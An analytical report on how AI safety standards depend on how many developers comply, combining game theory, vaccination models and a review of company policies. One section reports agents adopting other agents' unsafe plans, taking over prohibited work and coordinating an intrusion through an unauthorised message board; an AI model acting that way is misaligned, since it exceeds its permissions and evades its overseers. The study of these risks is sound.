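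Testers need a developer's cooperation only before its model is released. For an open-weight model, that is also the last time a bad result can stop the weights from spreading. Moonshot made Kimi K3 available to users on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July, which left the institutes little time to give a warning that could still have been useful.

### Pacing development

A pacing standard limits how fast developers build more capable models. It might require them to pause at a certain level of ability until they have better safeguards. The danger it addresses begins when any developer builds a model beyond that level, so the date depends on whichever developer does so first.

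Suppose six developers would reach a dangerous level after 12, 13, 15, 18, 26 and 36 months, and a standard requires each of them to pause for a year before reaching it. If only the leader pauses, the second developer gets there after 13 months, a delay of one month. If the first two pause, the third gets there after 15 months. If the first three pause, the fourth gets there after 18. If the first four pause, the leader gets there first, after 24 months, a delay of the full year. The fourth developer's pause adds six of those twelve months, more than any other. Pauses by the last two add nothing, because neither would get there before month 24 even without pausing.

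This standard has a threshold, but it depends on which developers comply as well as how many. The leader must comply, and so must every developer that trails it by less than the length of the pause. Once they do, compliance by developers further back adds no protection. Four adopters are therefore enough if they are the four most advanced, but even five are too few if the leader is the one missing, because the dangerous model then arrives after 12 months, as it would have with no standard.

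That status may change if the pause is longer. If it lasts 15 months instead of 12, the leader arrives after 27 months and the fifth developer after 26, so the fifth becomes pivotal. By Raschka's measure, a pause of more than about three months would already need Moonshot's participation. The actual figure could be higher or lower. Leading companies may have better unreleased models, which would put Moonshot further behind, and followers may slow down if they have less to imitate.

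Partial adoption might do harm. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would "set the pace" and the careful one would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Protection would then fall when the first developer paused, and recover only after enough others had paused too. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation has not yet arisen. It has a commercial interest in the conclusion, and the argument assumes that its safety research would do more good than the delay. In the example above, the leader gains one month by pausing alone, so its research would not have to do much good to outweigh the delay. If the leader were far ahead of its rivals, the delay would be longer and the argument weaker.

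### Agents that spread unsafe behaviour

An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks by itself, using tools such as a web browser. Agents can read each other's messages, shared files and posts on a common board. If one agent adopts an unsafe plan and others pick it up from its messages, the plan can spread like a disease, so the threshold from epidemiology may apply literally.

Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, calculate a reproduction number for such a spread. If k agents read each message, and each reader has a probability p of adopting the plan and passing it on, one affected agent affects this many others on average:

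R = k × p

A lasting outbreak is possible only if R is above one. Now suppose a standard requires developers to build agents that never adopt unsafe plans from other agents. If a share v of agents is fully resistant and agents mix at random, the reasoning is the same as for vaccination, and the spread stops when:

v > 1 − 1/R

If p is 0.1 and 20 agents read each message, then R is 2 and more than half of all agents must be resistant. If 100 agents read each message, R is 10 and more than 90% must be resistant. If 1,000 agents share a board and each reads every post, R is about 100 and the threshold is about 99%.

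The value of 0.1 for p is close to the lowest rate Wang and Saxena use, 10.7%, which comes from tests of how often current models follow harmful instructions hidden in what they read. They treat these rates as upper limits on p, since an agent that follows an instruction may not pass it on. They also point out that only the product of k and p matters, so making agents ten times harder to mislead gains nothing if each message then reaches ten times as many readers.

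A developer's contribution to this threshold is its share of the agents in contact with one another. Suppose six developers supply 45%, 25%, 15%, 8%, 5% and 2% of these agents, and all six comply. With 20 readers per message, the protection would survive if any one developer left, even the largest, because more than half the agents would still be resistant. With 100 readers, the protection would fail if any one of the three largest left. It would survive the loss of any one of the three smallest, but if the developers with 8% and 5% both left, only 87% of the agents would be resistant and it would fail.

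Clusters of vulnerable agents raise the threshold, as clusters of unvaccinated people do for measles. Suppose a company runs a large group of agents that all use one non-complying developer's model and mostly read one another's messages. A high share of resistant agents elsewhere will not stop an outbreak inside that group. Reliance on similar models seems common in at least one field. Of the 15 academic designs for financial trading agents that Wang and Saxena examined, 12 used the same family of models.

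The most direct evidence that agents adopt one another's unsafe plans comes from *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026), a study from a Tencent laboratory. The researchers propose that an agent occasionally adopts an unsafe plan by accident, other agents copy it, and the outcome depends on whether the plan spreads faster than agents recover or operators shut them down.

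The test of the copying step used 20 scenarios in areas such as finance, medical communication and software release. Each agent faced every scenario in three forms: a legitimate task, a direct request to do something prohibited, and an instruction to continue the unfinished work of another agent that was about to do the same prohibited thing. In the main experiment, with four models, agents caused harm in 0–5% of the legitimate tasks and in 40–95% of the cases where they took over unsafe work. Every model caused harm more often when taking over than when asked directly, and for one model the rate rose from 40% to 85%.

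These results suggest that an agent that rarely invents unsafe plans may still be quite likely to follow one. But Wu and colleagues tested only a single handover from one agent to the next, not an outbreak passing through several agents. They produced the unsafe work with a model whose refusals had been weakened, and naturally occurring cases may be more or less persuasive. The value of R in a real system is also unknown. Measuring it would require data on how often agents contact one another, how often they adopt and pass on a plan, and how soon they stop.

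Agents have coordinated on a large scale in at least one real incident. Wu and colleagues cite METR and Redwood's investigation of an intrusion at the AI company Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents used an unauthorised message board. The investigators counted about 1,200 participants on the board and about 700 agents that took part in the attack. Although this resembles an epidemic, Wu and colleagues note that the agents might have found the board independently or through something in their shared instructions. In that case, resistance to one another's messages would not have kept them away from it.

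The comparison with vaccination is weakest on immunity. People who recover from measles are normally immune for life, but an agent that drops an unsafe plan can adopt it again. A population of agents therefore cannot become resistant through past outbreaks, and developers have to make the agents resistant. None of the four models in the main experiment came close to full resistance, so at present a developer might adopt such a standard in good faith and still add little to v.

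Companies that run agents can also act without waiting for developers. They can limit how many agents read each message, which lowers R and therefore the share of agents that must be resistant. This is difficult because agents may have channels that nobody intended. Wu and colleagues showed that the default settings of a widely available testing setup let information pass between two agents' supposedly separate environments.

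For each kind of standard, the table shows how protection grows and whether a complying developer could leave without reducing it.

| Standard | Shape | Whose adoption counts | Can there be surplus participants? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-weight security | Close to weakest-link | Every developer near the frontier, and the strongest potential thieves | No |
| Misuse safeguards | Close to weakest-link against persistent users | Every developer whose model is more capable than the best unguarded one, including open-weight developers | No |
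| Common evaluations | Starts with two adopters, then levels off for measuring trends; additive for checking individual models | A varied group for trends; every developer for checking individual models | Yes for trends, no for checking individual models |
| Pacing of development | Threshold | Every developer that trails the leader by less than the length of the pause | Yes, developers further behind, until they catch up |
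| Resistance to unsafe behaviour from other agents | Epidemic threshold, at 1 − 1/R | Developers in proportion to their share of connected agents; companies that run agents can lower R | Yes in theory, but nobody has measured R in a real system |

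## Why firms join a standard and why they leave once it works

When a standard has a protection threshold, some companies could stop complying without making anyone less safe. Whether they would stop, and whether enough companies would join in the first place, depends on what each company gains from complying. A company that expects its rivals to comply has more to gain from complying itself under some standards and less under others.

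Most of the models below assume that companies care only about their own profits. Real managers may also care about the public, but a standard that would survive among selfish companies does not depend on managers' goodwill.

### The chance of being needed

*Participation and the Provision of Discrete Public Goods* (Palfrey and Rosenthal, 1984) analysed the simplest game of this kind. Each member of a group decides whether to pay a fixed amount without knowing what the others will do. If enough members pay, everyone benefits, including those who paid nothing. Otherwise nobody benefits, and those who paid lose their money.

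Suppose six developers share a standard that protects the public if at least four comply. Each developer gains $60 million a year when the protection holds, because a disaster would bring the whole industry lawsuits, lost customers and emergency laws. Complying costs a developer $15 million a year more than it saves, as in the earlier example of security spending.

A developer's own compliance changes the outcome only if exactly three of the other five comply. With fewer, its effort is wasted, and with more, the protection would have held anyway. It therefore gains from complying when:

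benefit × chance of being pivotal > cost

If each of the other five complies with probability p, independently of the rest, the chance that exactly three do is:

10 × p³ × (1 − p)²

The 10 is the number of ways to choose three companies out of five. For n companies and a threshold of m, Nöldeke and Peña (2020), in *Group size and collective action in a binary contribution game*, give the general formula, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b companies out of a:

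C(n − 1, m − 1) × pᵐ⁻¹ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵐ

If p is 0.8, the chance of being pivotal is about 20%, so complying is worth about $12 million (20% of $60 million), which is less than it costs. If p is 0.95, the chance is about 2% and complying is worth only $1.3 million. The chance is highest when p is 0.6, where it reaches 35% and complying is worth $21 million. When p is below 0.6, the chance falls again because the standard is more likely to fail even if the firm complies.

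So once a developer thinks its rivals are more than 60% likely to comply, becoming more confident that they will weakens its private incentive to comply. A standard that works well for several years would give managers that confidence.

Now suppose that the developers can see who is complying. If exactly four are, nobody gains by changing course. Each of the four would save $15 million by leaving but lose $60 million when the protection failed, and the other two already have the protection for free. If five or six comply, any one of them can save $15 million by leaving, without losing the protection. Selfish companies would therefore soon leave a standard that had more participants than it needed. If several left at once, each believing that it was the only one, too few could remain to maintain the protection.

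It is also stable for nobody to comply, since a single developer that joined would pay $15 million and achieve nothing.

The model does not determine which four developers bear the cost, and each would rather be one of the two that don't. Even two people can divide work unequally. In *Avatar Exposure and Strategic Coordination in Virtual Reality* (2026), a pair must recycle 84 items between them to earn a shared benefit. If one is going to recycle 56, the other does best by recycling 28 and stopping, and the first cannot recycle fewer without missing the target.

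If the developers cannot agree on who complies, each may end up complying with some probability. In this example the stable probability is about 76%, because each developer then has a 25% chance of deciding whether enough of them comply, and the expected benefit of complying equals its cost. At least four of the six comply about 85% of the time.

More developers make this worse, even if the number needed stays the same. With twelve developers and a threshold of four, each complies with a probability of about 32%, and the protection holds only 55% of the time. Nöldeke and Peña prove that for any threshold above one, a larger group is less likely to succeed in the best equilibrium where everyone behaves alike. Each member relies more on the others to contribute, and this outweighs the larger number of possible contributors.

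### Promises that bind only if others join

Palfrey and Rosenthal also considered a version of the game in which contributors get their money back if too few people pay. A developer could get a similar guarantee by making a conditional commitment, a promise to take a safety measure if specified other developers do the same, or only as long as they do. For example, it could promise to comply once three others have promised too.

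A refund helps a great deal when trust is low. Suppose p is 0.3. Without a refund, complying is worth about $8 million to the developer, because it has a 13% chance of being pivotal. With a refund, the developer pays only if at least three of the others comply, which happens 16% of the time. When it does pay, there is an 81% chance that exactly three others complied and its payment decides the outcome, so it would be willing to pay up to $49 million.

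When trust is high, the refund hardly matters. If p is 0.95, the developer almost always has to pay, yet its payment decides the outcome only 2% of the time. A conditional commitment can get a standard started because it removes the fear of paying for nothing. But developers are still tempted to leave the work to others, so the commitment doesn't stop those who aren't needed from leaving.

### Doing less because others must do more

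A company can also stay within the rules and quietly do less. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a company that builds a general-purpose AI system and a specialist that adapts it for a particular setting, such as hospitals. The builder works on safety first, the specialist can then make the product safer still, and they share the revenue.

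Suppose the builder and the specialist each earn $1 million per unit of safety in the finished product, and adding x units costs whoever does it x² million dollars. Without regulation, each adds half a unit, because any further safety would cost more than it earns, so the finished product has one unit. Now suppose a regulator requires the products that specialists sell to have at least 0.9 units. If the builder adds nothing, the specialist has to supply all 0.9 units and still makes a small profit. The builder then makes $0.9 million without spending anything, compared with $0.75 million after costs before the regulation. It therefore adds nothing, and the product's safety falls from 1 unit to 0.9.

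This simplified example keeps the revenue split fixed, while Laufer and colleagues let the companies negotiate it. They find that the effect still occurs in a wide range of settings, and that suitable standards for both companies can prevent it. The builder and the specialist are not rivals, but a developer could respond to its rivals' safeguards in the same way if those safeguards made its own seem less necessary.

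### Why voluntary vaccination stops short

When protection requires four of six developers to comply, each of the four has a reason to comply because it knows the protection would fail if it stopped. With vaccination in a country of millions, hardly any one person's choice decides whether the population is protected. Self-interested people get vaccinated to protect themselves, and they benefit less from it as others get vaccinated.

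Bauch and Earn (2004), in *Vaccination and the theory of games*, studied the choice this leaves parents. If enough other people are immune, even a tiny risk from the vaccine is greater than the risk from the disease. Self-interest may therefore prevent a country from eliminating a disease, even if every parent judges the risks correctly.

For the disease with an R₀ of 3, suppose people expect an outbreak and think getting vaccinated is a tenth as bad as getting the disease. They will choose vaccination as long as an unvaccinated person's chance of infection is above 10%. In the standard outbreak model, that chance drops to 10% when about 65% of people are immune, so uptake stops just short of the 67% threshold. If people think vaccination is three-tenths as bad as the disease, uptake stops at about 60%. It reaches the threshold only if people see no downside to vaccination.

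Uptake stops short of herd immunity, at a point where one more vaccination would still reduce the spread. The people who decline have decided that the remaining risk to themselves is small enough, not that herd immunity will protect them.

Bauch, Galvani and Earn (2003) modelled voluntary vaccination against a smallpox attack and found that coverage would probably fall below the best level for the population, substantially increasing expected deaths. Bauch and Earn also found that coverage is hard to restore after a vaccine scare, even if people come to see the vaccine as much safer again.

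Real behaviour fits this theory only partly. Perisic and Bauch (2009), in *Social Contact Networks and Disease Eradicability under Voluntary Vaccination*, mention past declines in coverage for the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and for an older whooping cough vaccine as consistent with it, and smallpox as a contrasting case. In the laboratory game reported in *Herd immunity and a vaccination game* (Lim and Zhang, 2020), enough people volunteered to reach herd immunity. Lim and Zhang attribute this partly to the chance of infection rising as vaccination fell, which made an epidemic a credible threat to anyone who held out.

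The closest match among AI standards is the one for agents that resist unsafe plans from other agents. A developer avoids trouble when its agents resist such plans, but this benefit shrinks as fewer of its rivals' agents spread them. If resistance is expensive, developers might stop improving it while unsafe plans could still spread widely.

### Security that is worth more when others have it

The economists Howard Kunreuther and Geoffrey Heal described the opposite pattern, which they called interdependent security. Their best-known example is airline baggage. An airline that screens its own passengers' bags can still lose a plane to a bomb in a bag transferred from an airline that does not. Screening is therefore a better investment when other airlines screen too.

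Securing model weights can work the same way. In the earlier theft example, complying cut a developer's chance of a damaging theft from 50% to 5%. If a theft from any of the six developers costs every one of them $60 million, a developer gains little from securing its own weights while thieves will probably steal from someone else anyway. It gains much more once all the others have secured theirs.

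The table compares this with the standard that needs four adopters. It shows how much complying is worth to a developer, in millions of dollars a year, depending on how likely each of its rivals is to comply. Complying costs $15 million in both cases.

| Chance that each rival complies | Standard with a threshold of four | Security against theft |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20.7 | 7.3 |
| 80% | 12.3 | 12.7 |
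| 95% | 1.3 | 18.5 |
| 100% | 0 | 20.9 |

A developer that is almost sure its rivals will comply has a good selfish reason to secure its weights, but almost none to comply with the other standard. When all six developers secure their weights, each one is still needed, so none wants to leave. But no developer wants to go first, because the first adopter would gain less than $1 million.

A company's departure also affects the two kinds of standard differently. If five developers comply with the standard that needs four and one drops out, the standard would fail if any of the remaining four left, so each has a strong reason to stay. But if all six have secured their weights and one stops, security is worth only $11 million to each of the others, which is less than it costs, so they would gain by stopping too. Each departure would make the next more attractive.

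The same process can work in the public's favour. Suppose a subsidy or better technology reduces the cost to $10 million, and a government persuades four developers to secure their weights. The fifth would gain $11 million from joining, so it joins. The sixth would then gain $21 million, so it joins too. Once all six have joined, the first four also have a selfish reason to continue, so the government can stop persuading them.

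OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019) describes similar spirals, in which growing trust leads more companies to cooperate or a loss of trust leads them to stop. It lists five conditions that favour cooperation: companies trust one another to reciprocate, gain a lot from shared safety, suffer together from failures, lose little if a rival cheats, and gain little by cheating themselves. The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, for example, hurt the whole American nuclear industry, which then set up and paid for its own private regulator.

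In OpenAI's account, trust helps because companies would prefer to be careful but fear being beaten to market. That assumption fits the theft example well. In the threshold example, however, managers who fully trust their rivals to comply have no selfish reason to comply themselves. A government that publicises how well everyone is complying could therefore strengthen a security standard but weaken one that needs only four adopters.

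### Known and unknown thresholds

Several experiments have tested whether people will pay enough to reach a threshold that prevents a shared loss. In 2008, Manfred Milinski and colleagues gave groups of six students €40 each and ten rounds in which to contribute to a joint account. If the group collected €120, an average of €20 each, everyone kept the rest of their money. If not, they all risked losing what they had left.

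When the risk was 90%, five of ten groups reached the target, compared with one of ten at 50% and none at 10%. The result at 10% is unsurprising, since a student who contributed nothing could expect to keep €36. But half of the groups failed even at 90%, when a student in a failing group could expect to keep at most €4.

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) put 400 students in groups of ten. The students could not talk to one another, but they could propose a group target and pledge a contribution before deciding how much to pay. Each student could buy up to ten poker chips for the group at 10 cents apiece and up to ten more at €1 apiece. Each member received 5 cents for every chip the group bought, but lost €15 if the group bought too few.

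When players knew that the group needed 150 chips, eight of ten groups succeeded. All ten succeeded when they knew the threshold but not the size of the loss, which could be between €10 and €20. When the threshold was uncertain and could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, no group avoided the loss, and average contributions fell from 151 chips to 77.

The players' incentives explain the difference. Suppose the threshold is 150 and all ten players have bought 15 chips. A player who buys one fewer saves €1 but loses €15. If the threshold could instead be anywhere from 100 to 200, one chip changes the chance of a loss by only one percentage point. Each player then gains 20 cents from the chip, 15 cents from the lower risk and the 5 cents that every chip earns. The group gains €2 in total, but the player who spent €1 on the chip gets back only 20 cents.

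Uncertainty also made players less likely to keep their pledges. When the threshold was known, 98% contributed at least as much as they had pledged, but when it was uncertain, 82% contributed less. Players facing an uncertain threshold had proposed higher targets than the other groups, and they said afterwards that they did this mainly to encourage others to contribute.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, then used the same game with narrower ranges around 150 to look for the point at which cooperation breaks down. Their theory predicted that players would cooperate if the range was less than 15.8 chips wide, because one more chip would then reduce a player's expected loss by more than its net cost of 95 cents.

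| Possible thresholds (chips) | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Players who kept their pledge |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145–155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140–160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135–165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100–200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

With a range of 145–155, all but six groups were certain to avoid the loss, and those six each had at least a 30% chance. With a range of 140–160, no group avoided it.

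The same reasoning applies to the six developers. Suppose nobody knows whether the threshold is three, four or five, and each is equally likely. If four already comply, a fifth raises the chance of protection by a third, which is worth $20 million to it, so it joins. If the true threshold is four, the fifth developer wasn't needed, but slight uncertainty led it to join. But if the threshold could be any number from two to six, each additional adopter raises the chance of protection by only a fifth. That is worth $12 million, less than the cost of complying, so selfish developers would all stay out.

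The players were students who risked a few euros in a single game, whereas companies that meet every year can reward and punish one another. The experiments are still evidence against any plan that depends on developers stopping exactly at a threshold. For most AI standards, nobody can estimate the threshold to within one developer.

### Early models of the AI race

In these games, everyone who contributes gives up the same amount. AI developers who slow down also fall behind their rivals. The early models of this problem treat development as a race in which each developer chooses to be either safe and slow or unsafe and fast.

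Han, Lenaerts and colleagues used such a model in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021), before any developer had a frontier safety framework. Two developers compete for a large prize. Unsafe development is cheaper and faster, but an unsafe winner may suffer a disaster and lose everything. Suppose unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast. If the probability of disaster is below 33%, both developers choose to be unsafe, which is also best for them overall. If it is above 78%, both choose to be safe, which is again best for them overall. Between those values, they would do better overall if both were safe, but competition leads them to be unsafe.

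Han and colleagues then let the developers pledge to be safe. If a developer breaks its pledge, its partner or an outside institution slows it down, while a developer that never pledges faces no penalty. These pledges greatly increased safe behaviour in the middle range without suppressing beneficial risk-taking, which punishing all unsafe development might do.

The result has limited bearing on public safety because a disaster in this model harms only the developer that took the risk, which is why a 30% chance of disaster can count as worth taking. The model fits a company that risks releasing an unreliable product, but not one whose AI system could help someone start an epidemic. It also includes no shared protection, so one developer's compliance can never become unnecessary because enough others comply.

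*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) compares people with language models in a similar game. In each round, a player advances one step by choosing safe development or one and a half steps by choosing unsafe development, which also gives a higher immediate payoff. The game lasts at least five rounds and then has a 20% chance of ending after each round. The leader wins 100 points but may lose everything, with a probability that depends on how often they chose unsafe development.

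Over the first five rounds, people chose unsafe development 56% of the time. The language models ranged from 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at 33%. People differed from one another far more than runs of the same model did. Pham and colleagues sorted the games into eleven common patterns of play. People showed all eleven, while nearly all of some models' games fell into two or three.

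The best predictor of a person's next choice was the opponent's previous choice, which carried almost half of the predictive weight in a statistical model. This fits OpenAI's account of self-reinforcing trust and distrust. The language models shared no such pattern, so researchers who used them in place of company managers would get an answer that depended mostly on which model they picked. The models may also not understand the game. A small model that Pham and colleagues tested separately recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the next state of the race correctly only 22% of the time.

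### When selfish rivals would slow down

In September 2026, several heads of AI companies publicly supported slowing frontier development. That month, Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, asked when companies would slow down voluntarily. In their model, unlike the earlier race models, a disaster harms both companies, whichever one caused it.

Two firms each choose at every moment how fast to develop, from zero (a pause) to one (full speed). A firm's capability is the sum of its past progress. Safety research advances at a fixed speed g, slower than full speed, and raises the level of capability that the world can handle. Fudenberg and Koh call this level the safety threshold. It differs from a protection threshold, which is a share of adopters.

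There is no danger while neither firm is above the safety threshold. Once the more capable firm passes it, both risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits, and the risk may grow as that firm moves further above the threshold. Until a disaster happens, a firm's profits grow at a rate α as its own capability advances at full speed, and shrink at a rate β as its rival's does.

Suppose g is 0.5, α is 0.3 and β is 0.1, measured per year. If both firms race from the safety threshold, their profits grow by α − β, or 20% a year. If both keep pace with safety research, they advance at half speed and their profits grow by 10% a year, but they face no risk. Racing therefore brings an extra 10 percentage points of growth. A constant yearly risk reduces the value of future profits just as slower growth does, so joint pacing is at least as profitable as joint racing if:

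effective hazard ≥ (1 − g) × (α − β) = 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1

The effective hazard is the constant risk that would make racing as valuable as it is with the real, changing risk. An effective hazard of 0.1 means about a 9.5% chance of disaster in a year.

When the effective hazard is below 0.1, pacing cannot last, because either firm would do better by racing whatever its rival did. Above 0.1, both firms can pace indefinitely, but racing also remains an equilibrium until the effective hazard exceeds (1 − g) × α, which is 0.15 here. This second limit is higher because a firm that slows down alone gives up its own growth and still suffers from its rival's. Above 0.15, permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium, because a firm in the lead would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival never did.

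Between 0.1 and 0.15, the outcome depends on what the firms expect of each other. Both would earn more by pacing, but neither can bring that about alone. In the pacing equilibrium, the leader waits near the safety threshold until the other firm catches up, and then they advance together. If the follower keeps racing after it catches up, the leader has given up its lead for only a brief period of safety. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, this leaves the leader about 1.5% worse off than if it had kept racing.

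Faster safety research makes pacing easier because firms that pace themselves give up less growth. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.75, the two limits fall by half, to 0.05 and 0.075. Patience also makes pacing easier if the risk grows during a race, since a patient firm cares more about the later, more dangerous years. Delay can make pacing impossible. Once firms are far above the safety threshold, they would lose so much growth and face so much risk while waiting for safety research to catch up that they prefer to keep racing.

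These limits show when restraint is profitable, which is very different from when the public needs it. With a constant hazard of 0.09, the firms in this example would race, even though the chance of a disaster within ten years would be 59%. The firms count only their own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also counted the harm to society.

Neither firm can be surplus in this model, because the danger depends on the more capable firm. If either one races ahead, the other's restraint no longer prevents the danger. With more than two firms, a firm far behind the leaders could be surplus, as in the earlier example of a one-year pause. But the pacing equilibrium suggests that it might not stay surplus, because the leaders' restraint gives it time to catch up, and the protection then depends on it too.

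### Secret progress

So far, each firm has been able to see immediately when its rival speeds up. In reality, developers use new models internally before they release them, so Fudenberg and Koh add a delay, L, between building a capability and deploying it. The rival cannot see the capability during this delay, and profits and risk begin only at deployment.

When the effective hazard is between the two limits, each firm deters the other from racing by threatening to race in response. Each paces until it sees a sign that the other is racing, then races forever. A longer detection delay, L, weakens this threat because a firm that cheats can build a lead of L × (1 − g) before its rival finds out. The rival can never close that lead if both then race at full speed. With a delay of one year and a g of 0.5, the lead is half a year of development at full speed.

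How long a delay pacing can withstand depends on the hazard above the safety threshold. Suppose that hazard is a constant 0.12 and firms discount future profits by 25% a year. Fudenberg and Koh's formula then gives a maximum delay of about 3.2 years. If the hazard is 0.11, the maximum is only 1.4 years. Above 0.15, pacing can last with any delay, because cheating is too dangerous even for a firm that is sure it won't be caught.

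Firms can therefore gain by agreeing to reveal their internal progress, for example to outside evaluators based at each company. A firm with nothing to hide would also benefit, since its rival would no longer have to guess whether it was still keeping to the agreement.

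## Company policies that depend on what competitors do

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm holds back as long as its rival does. Several AI companies have similar written clauses that tie their safety measures to their competitors'. These clauses show which facts about competitors the companies treat as reasons to do less or more on safety.

### Four kinds of term

Suppose one of the six developers publishes a policy on guarding its model weights. If it promises a certain level of security whatever its rivals do, that is an unconditional commitment. It might add an escape clause, which would let it relax a safety measure if competitors lack that measure. A matching clause would instead require it to equal the measures its competitors have taken. It might also recommend a level of security to the whole industry without promising to meet that level itself.

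If a rival weakens its security, an escape clause may let the company weaken its own. If the rivals all improve their security, a matching clause requires the company to improve its own too. An unconditional commitment stays the same in both cases. A recommendation creates no duty in either case, though rivals can learn from it which standard the company would like to see.

A company could also write a clause that let it stop complying once enough competitors did, as a surplus participant would want. Google, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic have not written one. Where their policies let them do less because of other developers, it is because another developer's protection is too weak.

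### Google's two revisions

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, once came close to making its whole policy conditional on what other developers did. In version 2.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in February 2025, Google called some of its safeguards recommendations for the industry collectively and said that its own adoption of the framework's protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". This escape clause had hardly any limits, because Google did not specify how many organisations had to adopt similar protocols or what it would do if they didn't.

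Version 3.0 of the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), published in September, omits the sentence warning that Google might not adopt its safeguards. Google still maintains there that the safeguards will protect society effectively only if all relevant organisations provide similar protection. Version 3.1 of the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published on 17 April, keeps the September wording and was the newest version on Google DeepMind's list in late July.

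Under its detailed rules, however, Google still considers competitors' models. When a Google model could help someone carry out, say, a biological attack, Google decides whether its safeguards are good enough for release partly by looking at other public models. If those are similarly capable and have few safeguards, Google reasons that releasing its own model probably adds little risk. Google can also judge its security adequate if it matches or exceeds that of other models with similar capabilities. It does not specify which models, so matching the least secure one might be enough.

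Google also changed its example of when it might lower a recommended security level. In February 2025, the example was a model no more capable than widely available models that had not demonstrably contributed to severe risks. That experience would suggest the ability was less dangerous than Google had feared. By April 2026, the example was a model no more capable than public models with weaker security, because better security would bring limited benefit. This reason can apply even if the ability is as dangerous as Google feared.

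Whether this is a good reason depends on how thieves choose their targets. In the earlier theft example, a second careless developer raises the chance of a theft from 61% to 80%, so the second developer's security still matters a lot. But if thieves concentrate on the first careless developer and have a 90% chance of success there, a second one with a 50% risk raises the total chance only from 92% to 96%.

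Google has a different policy for models that accelerate AI research. It can still compare its security with that of other models, but it does not list competitors' safeguards as a consideration in deploying such a model. For a model that could fully automate the work of any of its AI research teams, Google recommends the fourth of RAND's five security levels and says the whole field must adopt that level.

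### OpenAI's four conditions

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, dated 15 April 2025, added a clause that allows OpenAI to adjust its own requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. When it announced the change, OpenAI set four conditions for any adjustment: it must first rigorously confirm that the risks have changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, conclude that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

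The clause drew immediate criticism (Fortune, 2025). The condition about overall risk matters a lot, because a company can easily stay more protective than a competitor with no safeguards.

Suppose all six developers have such a clause, and each counts an increase of more than ten percentage points in the chance of a theft as meaningful. One developer has already abandoned its security. If a second did the same, the chance would rise by 18 points, which its clause would not allow. But if the second did so anyway for some other reason, a third would add just under ten points, which its clause would allow. The remaining three would then add five, three and one points in turn. Together, these five developers would raise the chance of a theft from 61% to 98%, although four of them could each report that they had added no meaningful risk.

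Safeguards against misuse raise a similar problem. A competitor that offers an unguarded model through its own website could still add safeguards later. If OpenAI dropped its own safeguards, the competitor would have much less reason to add them, because criminals could use OpenAI's model instead.

OpenAI may still change the clause. When it published a separate document about legal requirements in May 2026, it still described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). By August, it was rewriting the framework after its Astra model came close to a critical threshold for cyberattacks, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

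### Meta's "uniquely enable" test

Meta's 2025 Frontier AI Framework, one of the twelve policies that METR compares, accounts for competitors through its risk test, so it does not need a separate clause about them. Meta lists catastrophic scenarios and asks whether a model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry one out, meaning that they could not do it with existing tools and resources. If the model would, and Meta cannot reduce the risk, Meta stops developing it.

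The test's result can depend on which company releases first. Suppose Meta and a rival both build models that would let a small group carry out the same attack. Meta's model would uniquely enable the attack if neither model were public, but not if the rival had already released its own without safeguards, because the group would no longer need Meta's. In that case the test works like an escape clause, although it doesn't mention competitors.

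Meta's test is also harder to see in operation, because a competitor's release can change whether a model is classified as dangerous. A company that moves a model out of its most dangerous category this way has not relaxed any rule, so it has no adjustment to announce. OpenAI defines its "High" threshold for biology and chemistry against the tools of 2021, and Google measures misuse against a world without generative AI. A competitor's release therefore affects only which safeguards they may decide to require, not how they classify a model.

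### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

Anthropic's policy used to read like an unconditional commitment. In version 2.2 (May 2025), Anthropic described it as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that would keep the risks below acceptable levels. Whether Anthropic could proceed depended on the risk from its own models, regardless of what its competitors were doing.

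Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy took effect on 24 February 2026 and split it into two parts. One covers what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies, and the other covers what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic will promote the industry-wide measures but "cannot commit to following" them alone.

Anthropic's plans for itself are close to its recommendations for the industry on the less advanced dangers. If a model could help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic will maintain or improve its existing protections, and it expects to keep meeting its own recommendation. The plans and the recommendation differ much more for a model that could automate AI research. Anthropic recommends that the developer of such a model be able to argue strongly that nobody could use or steal it to cause a catastrophe, even with a leading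 state's backing. A company could carry out all of Anthropic's own plans and still fall short of this recommendation. Those plans include ambitious research on security, complete logs of important development work, systematic tests of how its models behave, and public reports on the remaining risks.

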